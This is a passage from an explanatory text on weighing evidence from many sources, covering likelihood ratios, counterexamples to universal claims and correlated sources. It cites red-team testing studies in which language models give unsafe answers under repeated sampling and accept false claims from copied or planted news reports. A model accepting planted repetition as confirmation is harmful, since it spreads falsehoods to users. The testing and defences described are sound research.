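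The rule assumes independent sources, even starting odds and known accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examine what happens when accuracies must be estimated from track records. A source that has been right three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula would give it infinite weight. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The better source in the example then has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, so four weak sources can tie with it. Berend and Kontorovich note that this more cautious rule can't take full advantage of one highly competent source. They also show that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies.

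### Where the ratios come from

So far the likelihood ratios have been given, but in practice somebody has to choose them. Forensic scientists have argued over this because many of them report ratios to courts. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that Bayes' theorem applies to a person's own ratios and does not justify a juror in adopting an expert's. The ratio depends on what a person includes under "the claim is false". If a fingerprint did not come from the defendant, many other people could have left it, and the probability of the evidence is an average over them, weighted by how likely each seems to be the source. The ratio also depends on a statistical model, and Lund and Iyer maintain that even professional statisticians cannot identify one model as authoritative.

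They propose to calculate the ratio under every model that meets a stated standard of reasonableness and report the range of results for several such standards. In reply, *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) defends the likelihood ratio as the most informative summary of evidence and recommends presenting it with an explanation of how the expert constructed it. The two sides disagree about how much authority a single number should have, but both would show the reader the assumptions behind it.

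A range can be uncomfortably wide. The table gives the probability of the claim in the nine-against-one example for different ratios, starting from even odds.

| Ratio of each of the nine studies | Tenth study 1/20 | Tenth study 1/100 | Tenth study 1/500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 7% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 51% |

With the tenth study at 1/100, the claim becomes more likely than not once each of the other nine has a ratio above 1.67, though the tally is nine to one either way. The difference between 1.5 and 1.67 is about half a deciban per study, which is at or below the limit of what Good believed people could perceive. Nobody can judge a study that finely by reading it. The example proves that one result can outweigh nine, but reviewers who find similar figures in a real review should conclude that the evidence is close to balanced, which is still very different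 from 90% agreement.

Measurement can narrow the range in some fields. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) calculates ratios from studies that test examiners on cases with known answers, but warns that such a number is not a thorough assessment of the evidence in a particular case. Researchers can also use known answers to check ratios that have already been assigned. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, define ratios as calibrated if they mean what they appear to mean, so a ratio of 1/100 should occur a hundred times as often for false claims as for true ones. Research reviews rarely have enough settled questions for this test.

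Analysts may also choose ratios to suit a conclusion. Someone who dislikes the tenth study could give it a ratio of 1/20 and the other nine a ratio of 2 each, and the probability would rise from 28% to 96%. In an example from Lazic, the evidence fits a lone killer and a group of six unconnected killers equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Preferring the simpler story then depends entirely on a penalty for the other one, and Lazic accepts that the size of the penalty is a matter of judgement.

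Analysts can limit this freedom by deriving ratios from a study's design, such as its power and error rate, before they see its result. Several analysts can also assign ratios separately and compare them. Good recommends judging the evidence both in pieces and as a whole, and checking that the judgements agree. He also recommends imagining that the evidence had arrived in a different order.

Counting has the same problem, because a tally implicitly gives every study the same ratio. If all ten studies had a weight of 1.76 decibans, the nine-to-one split would leave a margin of eight studies and a probability of 96%, the same result the biased analyst obtained. A critic can at least dispute an explicit ratio of 1/20. But if the analysts all learned the same mistaken assumption, they will agree on the wrong ratio. Somebody also still has to decide which models are reasonable enough to include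 in the range.

### Ten results and two claims

A ratio has no meaning until the analyst specifies both the claim and its alternative, and small changes to the claim can reverse the answer. If the claim is that the drug raises recovery from 50% to 53%, the trial with 900 patients per group has a power of only about 25%. Its failure to find a significant difference now has a ratio of 0.79, or −1 deciban instead of −20. The nine trials with 15 patients per group also provide weaker evidence, because if the claim is true, the drug group would come out ahead only slightly more often than if the drug did nothing. Each has a ratio of about 1.15, but together they are worth 5.5 decibans, which outweighs the large trial.

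The total is now 4.5 decibans in favour, which raises a probability of 50% to 74%. The same ten trials count against a ten-point benefit and modestly support a three-point one. "Does the drug work?" covers both claims, so a system that extracts only a "yes" or "no" from each trial loses the information needed to distinguish them. Sensitivity checks on the ratios will not reveal the mistake if every analyst is using the same vague question. Lazic therefore begins with a well-defined question and at least two specific, mutually exclusive answers before turning to the evidence.

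## When one counterexample refutes a claim

One confirmed exception refutes a universal claim such as "this drug never causes liver failure", and no number of further results can change that. By contrast, when ten trials test whether a drug raises the recovery rate, one strong result can outweigh nine weak ones, but enough further weak results can outweigh the strong one.

### Popper's asymmetry

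The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of scientific method on this difference. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that seeing any number of white swans does not justify the conclusion that all swans are white. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A universal claim covers every case, including those nobody has examined.
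2. People can examine only a limited number of cases.
3. However many of those cases agree with the claim, an unexamined one may be an exception, so agreement cannot prove the claim.
4. "All swans are white" means the same as "no swan is not white", so a single black swan makes it false.

Step 3 does not apply if the claim covers a list short enough to check completely. "Every trial in this review lasted at least a year" is a universal claim, and a reader can prove it by checking each trial. But most universal claims in research also cover future patients, other places or infinitely many numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which implies that no perpetual motion machine exists anywhere.

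Popper also denied that agreeing cases can make a theory even probable. He argued that any rule for assigning such probabilities would need a justification, which would need another, and so on without end. Likelihood ratios also rely on assumptions, so they do not escape this objection, but a reader who accepts those assumptions can use the ratios to measure how strongly agreeing cases support a theory.

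Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. If the drug never causes it, this result is certain. If the drug causes it in one patient in 100, the probability of this result is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the result provides about 44 decibans of evidence against that rate. If the drug causes it in one patient in 10,000, the probability is about 90%, so the result provides less than half a deciban of evidence against that rate. Cases that agree with a claim can therefore nearly rule out frequent exceptions while providing little evidence against rare ones.

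### What 1,000 clean cases establish

Statisticians use the rule of three to put a limit on how common exceptions could be. If exceptions occur independently at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The rule finds the rate at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A thousand cases without an exception are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If a million people take the drug, a rate at that upper limit would mean 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million cases without an exception, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

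Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. In the earlier example of 300 trials with 100 patients each, if none of the 30,000 patients had liver failure, the rule limits the rate to about one in 10,000. That limit is ten times the rate of one in 100,000 that those trials would probably have missed.

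The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the claim covers and that observers would have noticed an exception. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm in each study, how many patients they followed and for how long. If investigators detect only half of all liver failures, the limit for 1,000 patients doubles to 0.6%. If they follow patients for only a month, their results set no limit on harm that appears after a year.

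### Existence and averages

The asymmetry reverses for existential claims. One unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, but no number of failed searches would refute it. A counterexample to "the drug never causes liver failure" also proves "the drug sometimes causes liver failure". Software that gives special treatment to a lone dissenting source therefore has to check the form of the claim first, because the source may refute a universal claim but may only add one more failed search against an existential one.

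Averages and rates have no such asymmetry. One patient who gets worse changes the average of 1,000 patients only slightly, and a single failure can even support the lower of two failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. Suppose the model responds harmfully to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a test with 520 prompts produces one harmful answer. The testers should expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. The single harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, even though it refutes the claim that the model never responds harmfully.

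### Nine hundred million agreeing cases

Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because faulty instruments are not a concern. In 1919 George Pólya made a conjecture about prime factors, counted with repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. As MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture* presents it, the claim is that for any limit from 2 upwards, the whole numbers up to that limit with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Up to 10, for instance, each group has five members.

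In *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*, Brent and van de Lune (2011) report that Pólya had checked every limit up to 1,500 and that by 1956 D. H. Lehmer had checked up to 600,000 without finding an exception. In 1958, they write, C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false without identifying a case where it fails.

Lehman (1960) gave the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in *On Liouville's Function*. Checking every limit up to a billion would have taken at least 1,000 hours on his computer, so he used theory to predict where counterexamples might lie and tested values there. The seventh value he tested was a counterexample. In 1980 M. Tanaka found the smallest one, 906,150,257.

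The conjecture therefore holds for more than 900 million consecutive limits before it fails. If those cases were a random sample, the rule of three would put the rate of exceptions below about three in a billion. But mathematicians checked the smallest numbers first, and those are not a random sample. Brent and van de Lune cite an estimate, based on hypotheses that were unproved when they wrote, that the conjecture holds for about 99.988% of limits. Exceptions would then be tens of thousands of times as common as that upper limit, although the estimate gives smaller numbers more weight than an ordinary percentage would.

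Theory was a better guide to whether the conjecture was true than the count of confirmed cases. In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply an unexpected relationship among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Brent and van de Lune write that, after Ingham's result, Haselgrove's disproof was no surprise. Lehmer's later checks up to 600,000 did little to weaken Ingham's evidence, since a false conjecture could easily hold that far.

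A weaker version of Pólya's observation is true. Brent and van de Lune prove that numbers with an odd number of prime factors predominate in a certain weighted average. The pattern does not always hold, but it is defensible to say that it holds "usually" or "on average".

### A claim no single case could refute

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube has three dimensions, six facets and a diameter of three.

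In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a polytope with d dimensions and n facets has a diameter of at most n − d. Francisco Santos refuted this with a single polytope in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010). It has 43 dimensions and 86 facets, so under the conjecture its diameter would be at most 43, but two of its corners are more than 43 edges apart.

Mathematicians then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It states that some polynomial in d and n limits the diameter of every polytope (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). One polytope can't refute this, because some polynomial is always large enough to exceed its diameter. A refutation needs an infinite family of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow any polynomial. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that such a family exists. Kalai had led a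 public collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Researchers had disagreed about the conjecture, and most would not have bet on either answer. Trying examples would not have helped, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

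Huiberts considers the practical consequences limited. The conjecture matters to the simplex method, which solves planning problems by moving from corner to corner of a polytope. The refutation ends hope of a speed guarantee for the textbook version of the method, but working software uses techniques missing from that version, such as changing the constraints slightly. The refutation therefore barely affects the separate claim that the simplex method is fast in practice.

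Agreement among experts can also make a counterexample harder to find, because fewer people look for one. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a kind of square grid of points has close to the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a better arrangement. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists what a human would have needed to find it, including a willingness to bet against Erdős's opinion. When nobody has reported an exception, a reader should ask how many people tried to find one.

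### "This system never does that"

Claims about software are often universal, such as "at its most predictable setting, this model never answers these prompts unsafely". In one experiment, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt from a safety test 100 times at several temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, and at zero the model should give nearly the same answer every time. About 5.5% of the answers at temperature zero were failures. Some were explicitly harmful, and any one of those refutes the claim.

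Broadwater notes that standard safety benchmarks usually run each prompt one to three times. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 5.5% of the time would pass three runs 84% of the time, but 100 runs less than 1% of the time. The models the study names, such as GPT-4o, are old, so its failure rates don't show how often current systems fail.

Kaur distinguishes how often a model fails from whether it can produce a harmful answer at all. One reproduced failure can nearly settle the second question, while tests that find no failures are almost no evidence that the model can't fail if failures are rare. But a person or another model still has to judge whether the answer was harmful, and that judgement can be wrong.

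### When a background assumption is at fault

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a theory in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to the whole of knowledge. To get a prediction from a theory, scientists must add assumptions about their instruments and the conditions of the test. Popper accepts this in his opening chapter, where he derives predictions "with the help of other statements, previously accepted". If the prediction fails, at least one of the statements behind it is false, but scientists cannot tell which by logic alone.

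Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets, looked for another and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers again looked for an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit.

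Probability can be used to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions behind the test. Suppose a scientist is 99% sure of a theory and 90% sure of an assumption about the equipment, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that the prediction cannot fail if both are true and is equally likely to fail in every other case. Before the test, the chance that only the assumption is false is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and the chance that the theory is false is 0.01. After the prediction fails, the theory's probability falls to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.01), or about 91%, and the assumption's falls to about 8%.

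If the scientist had tested the equipment first and become 99.9% sure of it, the same failed prediction would lower the theory's probability to 9%. Exceptions can therefore still count against a theory despite Duhem's objection, but how much they count depends on how well people have checked everything else. Quine maintained that a person can always keep a theory by changing enough other beliefs, but those changes often have consequences that others can test, as when someone blames a cable and a technician can inspect it.

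### Redefining the claim

Defenders of a claim can also accept the exception and change what the claim means. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which follows the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces). According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each and gives 4. A defender can reply that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. Someone who does this for every exception ends up defining a polyhedron as a solid that fits the formula.

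Popper made a similar complaint about Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Marxism began by making genuine predictions and that its followers added new hypotheses to rescue it when those predictions failed.

Still, narrowing a claim is often the right response to an exception. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* lists the original Hirsch conjecture as unsolved in four dimensions, although mathematicians have found counterexamples in as few as 19 dimensions. The Jacobian conjecture states that if a function built from polynomials meets a certain condition, another such function must reverse it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a short formula that refutes the conjecture in more than two dimensions.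 That also left a narrower claim open, the two-dimensional version, which dates from 1884.

These narrower claims are legitimate because anyone can count the dimensions before knowing whether the conjecture holds there. Similarly, "The drug never causes liver failure in people with healthy livers" is a fair revision if doctors test the patients' livers before treatment. "The system never gives harmful answers in normal use" is fair only if its makers define normal use before the next test, because otherwise they can call any use that produces a harmful answer abnormal.

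Narrowing a claim also leaves less of the old evidence to support it. If 400 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example had liver disease, only 600 failure-free cases apply to the revised claim, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

### How error limits the value of an exception

Other mathematicians can check a short formula for themselves, but an exception found in a laboratory or hospital is harder to verify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a claim, since bias or a measurement error may have produced it.

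In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. This would have been a counterexample to the rule that nothing travels faster than light. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrino events, and a repeat with shorter pulses gave the same answer.

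Early in 2012 the OPERA team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, measured seven neutrinos, all consistent with the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000, because the same faults had affected all 15,000.

Likelihood ratios show how much the possibility of such a fault matters. Suppose a sound study always reports an exception if the claim is false and does so once in 1,000 times if the claim is true. The study's nominal ratio, calculated as if it were certain to be sound, is 1,000, or 30 decibans. Now suppose the study has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed study reports an exception half the time whether or not one exists.

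Probability of the report if the claim is false = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

Probability of the report if the claim is true = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

Likelihood ratio against the claim = 0.975/0.026 ≈ 38

The ratio has fallen from 1,000 to 38, which is about 16 decibans. More precise measurement would hardly help because, as the table shows, the chance of a flaw limits how high the ratio can go. Even if a sound study never reported a false exception, the ratio would be 0.975/0.025 = 39.

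| Chance that the study is flawed | Actual ratio if nominal ratio is 1,000 | Actual ratio if nominal ratio is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 38 | 39 |
| 1% | 166 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 667 | 1,995 |

Kaur finds a similar limit for tests of AI models. If a testing procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/ε, so a false-positive probability of 2.6% limits the ratio to about 38.

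The conclusion a likelihood ratio of 38 supports depends on the starting odds. A reader who thought a claim equally likely to be true or false should now consider it 97% likely to be false. A physicist who gave faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in 10,000 should raise that to only about one in 260, and so has good reason to check the experiment's cables for faults before revising relativity.

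Repeating a study raises the limit on the strength of the evidence only if the repetition can avoid the original flaw. If a second study uses the same equipment and the fault persists, two reports of an exception have a combined likelihood ratio of 39, barely more than that of one report. If another team uses its own equipment and its errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 1,400.

### False exceptions in large collections

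Even a very low error rate produces false exceptions if a collection is large enough. Suppose a universal claim is true, 1,000 independent studies check it, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting an exception by mistake. The probability of at least one false exception is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

If a universal claim is true but each independent check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting an exception, the chance of at least one false report is about 63% with 1,000 checks and above 99.99% with 10,000. A reader who rejects every universal claim as soon as any source reports an exception will therefore reject many true ones. Knowing only that at least one of 1,000 studies reports an exception is weak evidence against the claim, because this is at most about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

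Checking the reported exceptions solves most of this problem and takes little work, since the 1,000 studies yield only one false report on average. If someone checks each exception by an independent method that also has a 0.1% error rate, the chance that any false exception survives falls from 63% to 0.1%.

Automated synthesis can add errors, and they may be much more common than one in 1,000. Achterberg and colleagues' extraction software was right in more than four out of five entries, which still allows many mistakes. When software finds an exception, somebody should first read the passage in the original source. Missing a "not" or mixing up the treatment and comparison groups can make an agreeing study look like a counterexample, or hide a real one.

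The number of exceptions also matters. If mistakes produce an average of one false exception per 1,000 studies, a collection that size will contain five or more only about 0.4% of the time. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends a similar calculation for drugs, in which reviewers work out how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given how common the illness is without the drug and how many people took it. They then repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, because doctors may not report every one. A few liver failures among a thousand users are much harder to attribute to chance than the same number among millions.

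Reviewers sometimes have to count votes to decide whether a case is a genuine exception. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimates how accurately reviewers recognise an adverse event, meaning harm to a patient from medical care. The average reviewer recognised about 64% of real events and wrongly reported an event in about 17% of other cases, so a positive verdict from one reviewer is only 3.8 times as likely for a real event as for another case. The probability that a case was an adverse event was below 1% if nine or fewer of 30 reviewers called it one, and above 99% if 14 or more did.

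These reviewers all judged the same case, so their votes helped settle whether it was real. Counting patients who had no adverse event would not have answered that question. Popper compared an accepted observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn.

### What an exception earns before and after checking

A report should include a reported exception to a universal claim immediately, however many sources agree with the claim, and somebody should check the exception. The report should give the exact wording of the claim, the conditions under which the exception occurred and the source that recorded it. Until somebody has checked the exception, the report can describe the evidence as "999 of 1,000 studies found no exception; one reported an exception that nobody has confirmed". It should not use "never" as though the question were settled, or declare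 the claim false.

If an independent check confirms the exception, the universal claim is false. The 999 agreeing studies can still help estimate how rare exceptions are or support a narrower claim. If the check finds a loose cable or a misread table, the claim is as well supported as it was before. The report should record what went wrong, or the next person to find the original study may present it as a new refutation.

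Some exceptions cannot be checked, for example because a patient has died and the hospital kept no blood samples. The report should then leave the question open and estimate how likely the exception is to be real. That estimate may be enough for a decision. A doctor who can choose an equally effective drug can stop prescribing this one without proof of liver failure, while a doctor with no alternative may reasonably wait for a second case.

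## When agreement among sources means something

The best-known argument for counting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Suppose three sources are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, so the majority is right slightly more often than a single source. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and for sources that are right only 40% of the time.

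| Number of sources | Majority right, accuracy 0.6 | Majority right, accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Counts of significant results from low-powered trials fail because they break the accuracy condition, while counts of the same trials' directions meet it.

To apply the theorem, a reader need only assume that each source is more accurate than a coin flip, whereas weighting sources by accuracy requires an estimate of how accurate each one is. If the sources are also equally accurate, no other way of combining their answers does better than counting them.

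### One bad source among many

A count also limits the damage that one faulty or planted source can do. If eleven independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Replacing one of them with a source that always supports the wrong answer lowers that to 85%. But if a rule follows whichever source makes the strongest claim, such as the largest effect or the smallest p-value, a forger can make it wrong every time by inventing a more extreme number than anyone else reported.

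Adding up weights of evidence is open to the same attack if the software takes each source's stated strength at face value. Ten honest sources with an accuracy of 0.7 provide a total of at most 37 decibans, but a forged study with a likelihood ratio of one in a million provides −60. An analyst who allows for a 5% chance that the study is flawed, as in the neutrino example, would limit it to about −16 decibans, so ten unanimous honest sources would outweigh it. A count gives every source the same limit, but this means a genuine exception gets no more weight than a forged one, so counting can't replace checking the exception.

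The protection weakens as bad sources multiply. With three planted sources among the eleven, the majority is right only 55% of the time. False reports are also easy to copy. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, simulated a program that learns from a stream of news. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports rejected every lie told by just two colluding outlets, but accepted every lie that began with one outlet and appeared in ten copies. It also accepted only a quarter of the true claims, because the rest had too few reports.

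### How much dependent sources are worth

Sources can make the same mistake without copying or contacting one another. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, before the financial crisis, who shared theoretical assumptions about the economy and had seen the same bank balance sheets, which looked safe. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors normally share their evidence too. If the evidence at trial points to the wrong verdict in one case in ten, even an enormous jury that reads it correctly will be wrong that often.

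Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, which are that jurors err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Across all trials, each juror is usually right, but the jurors tend to be wrong together when the evidence is misleading. Among only those trials, their mistakes may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

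The effective number of sources measures the loss. Suppose k sources each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of

v × [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do as well:

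effective number = k/[1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine sources with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation it never exceeds two.

| Correlation of errors | 9 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
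| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low". Even with a correlation of 0.1, which a reviewer could easily overlook, a hundred studies provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

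When several readers report on one document, part of each report's error comes from the document and part from the reader. Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that if readers make their mistakes independently, the correlation r between their reports' errors is the share of the error variance that comes from the document. A second reader can then correct the first reader's mistakes, but adding readers can't correct errors in the document.

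Bara tested this with a small language model that read short, somewhat inaccurate memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. He combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval for the true revenue. The interval contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because it had become far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it contained the true value 93% of the time.

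The memos' errors implied a correlation of 0.33, which would make 32 reports worth about 2.9 independent ones. But the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. Together, these give a total correlation of about 0.81, which lowers the most that any number of reports could be worth from three independent ones to about 1.2. Running the same model again on the same document therefore adds very little.

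A reader often can't tell from the reports alone whether they are independent or copied. Bara gives the example of two reports, each right 70% of the time, that both answer "yes" to a question with even starting odds. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability of "yes" is 70%. If they are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. The reader needs to know where the reports came from to tell which probability applies.

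### Repeated text against a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models respond to the number of sources or merely to repeated text. They used 13 open-weight (downloadable) models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, place or product that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. Each table had a source named above it, and they measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer.

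When each side had one table, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then showed the models the social media user's table twice and the government's once. All 13 models favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the average shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government.

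Repeating a table had nearly the full effect even without a second source, and adding a second source made little difference unless its table appeared separately. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained the smallest Gemma 3 model in the test, with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when none was. They also prompted it to consider the sources' credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated table that had no named source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. For repeated social media tables, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

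All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. The results are good evidence that repetition can override credibility, but they don't show how often it does in current models. The researchers point out that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their tables, though real documents are harder to match.

### Reprints that pass for confirmation

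News outlets often print the same story. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy in another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from the same news agency and 40 from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, mostly standard text such as login pages.

They then asked four language models to judge claims about invented people as true or false. When given no report, the models accepted almost none of the 80 false claims. The table shows the share they accepted after reading one report, three identical reports from different invented outlets, or the same three reports with a note that all were reprints of one wire story.

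| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The copies greatly increased the two small models' acceptance of the false claims, and the note didn't significantly change it. With ten copies instead of three, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, so these models were not simply counting copies. The names of the outlets also affected acceptance. When three copies all came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

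For the two Gemini models, the rise in acceptance from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, which left little room for an increase. Pro accepted 64% of the claims after a single report but none after three reprints with the note, so it didn't treat the reprints as one report. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. A shared origin is a reason to count reports once, but hardly a reason to believe them less than a single report.

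Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models from 2024, and the Gemini 2.5 models are from 2025, so newer models may recognise literal copies more reliably. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than their responses to single messages would predict.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before the model saw them. They inserted false claims into real news articles, used software to group the articles that seemed to share an origin, and showed the model only the earliest report in each group. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, but this overstates the method's benefit because the same software had found the copied articles in the first place. For articles reworded by a language model, which the software had not selected, the share fell from 67% to 14%.

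Removing copies lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points and Llama 3.2's by 10. The test for reworded articles, which checks for new names and figures, recognised only 17% of the cases in which journalists had written their own versions of a shared source. Removing copies also did nothing against outlets that agreed on a lie without copying each other.

### Two papers from one trial

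In research, dependent sources rarely look like copies. A clinical trial may lead to a main report, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up, each with its own title and authors. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate confirmations. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first received the main report of the STRIVE trial, and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

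When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two additions came from an independent trial, it answered correctly in all ten attempts, and it did equally well on two other medical topics. But when they asked it in separate conversations to assess the combined evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts across the three topics. It handled literal repeats correctly every time, so its mistake concerned different papers about the same patients.

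On two further topics, Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four attempts in five to none, and it still credited the truly independent trials. Two models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, still made the error every time. The test was small, with five topics and repeated attempts at each, and OpenAI has since released newer models. But it suggests that a system shouldn't rely on a model to use a connection just because the model can identify it.

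### When counting each source once does harm

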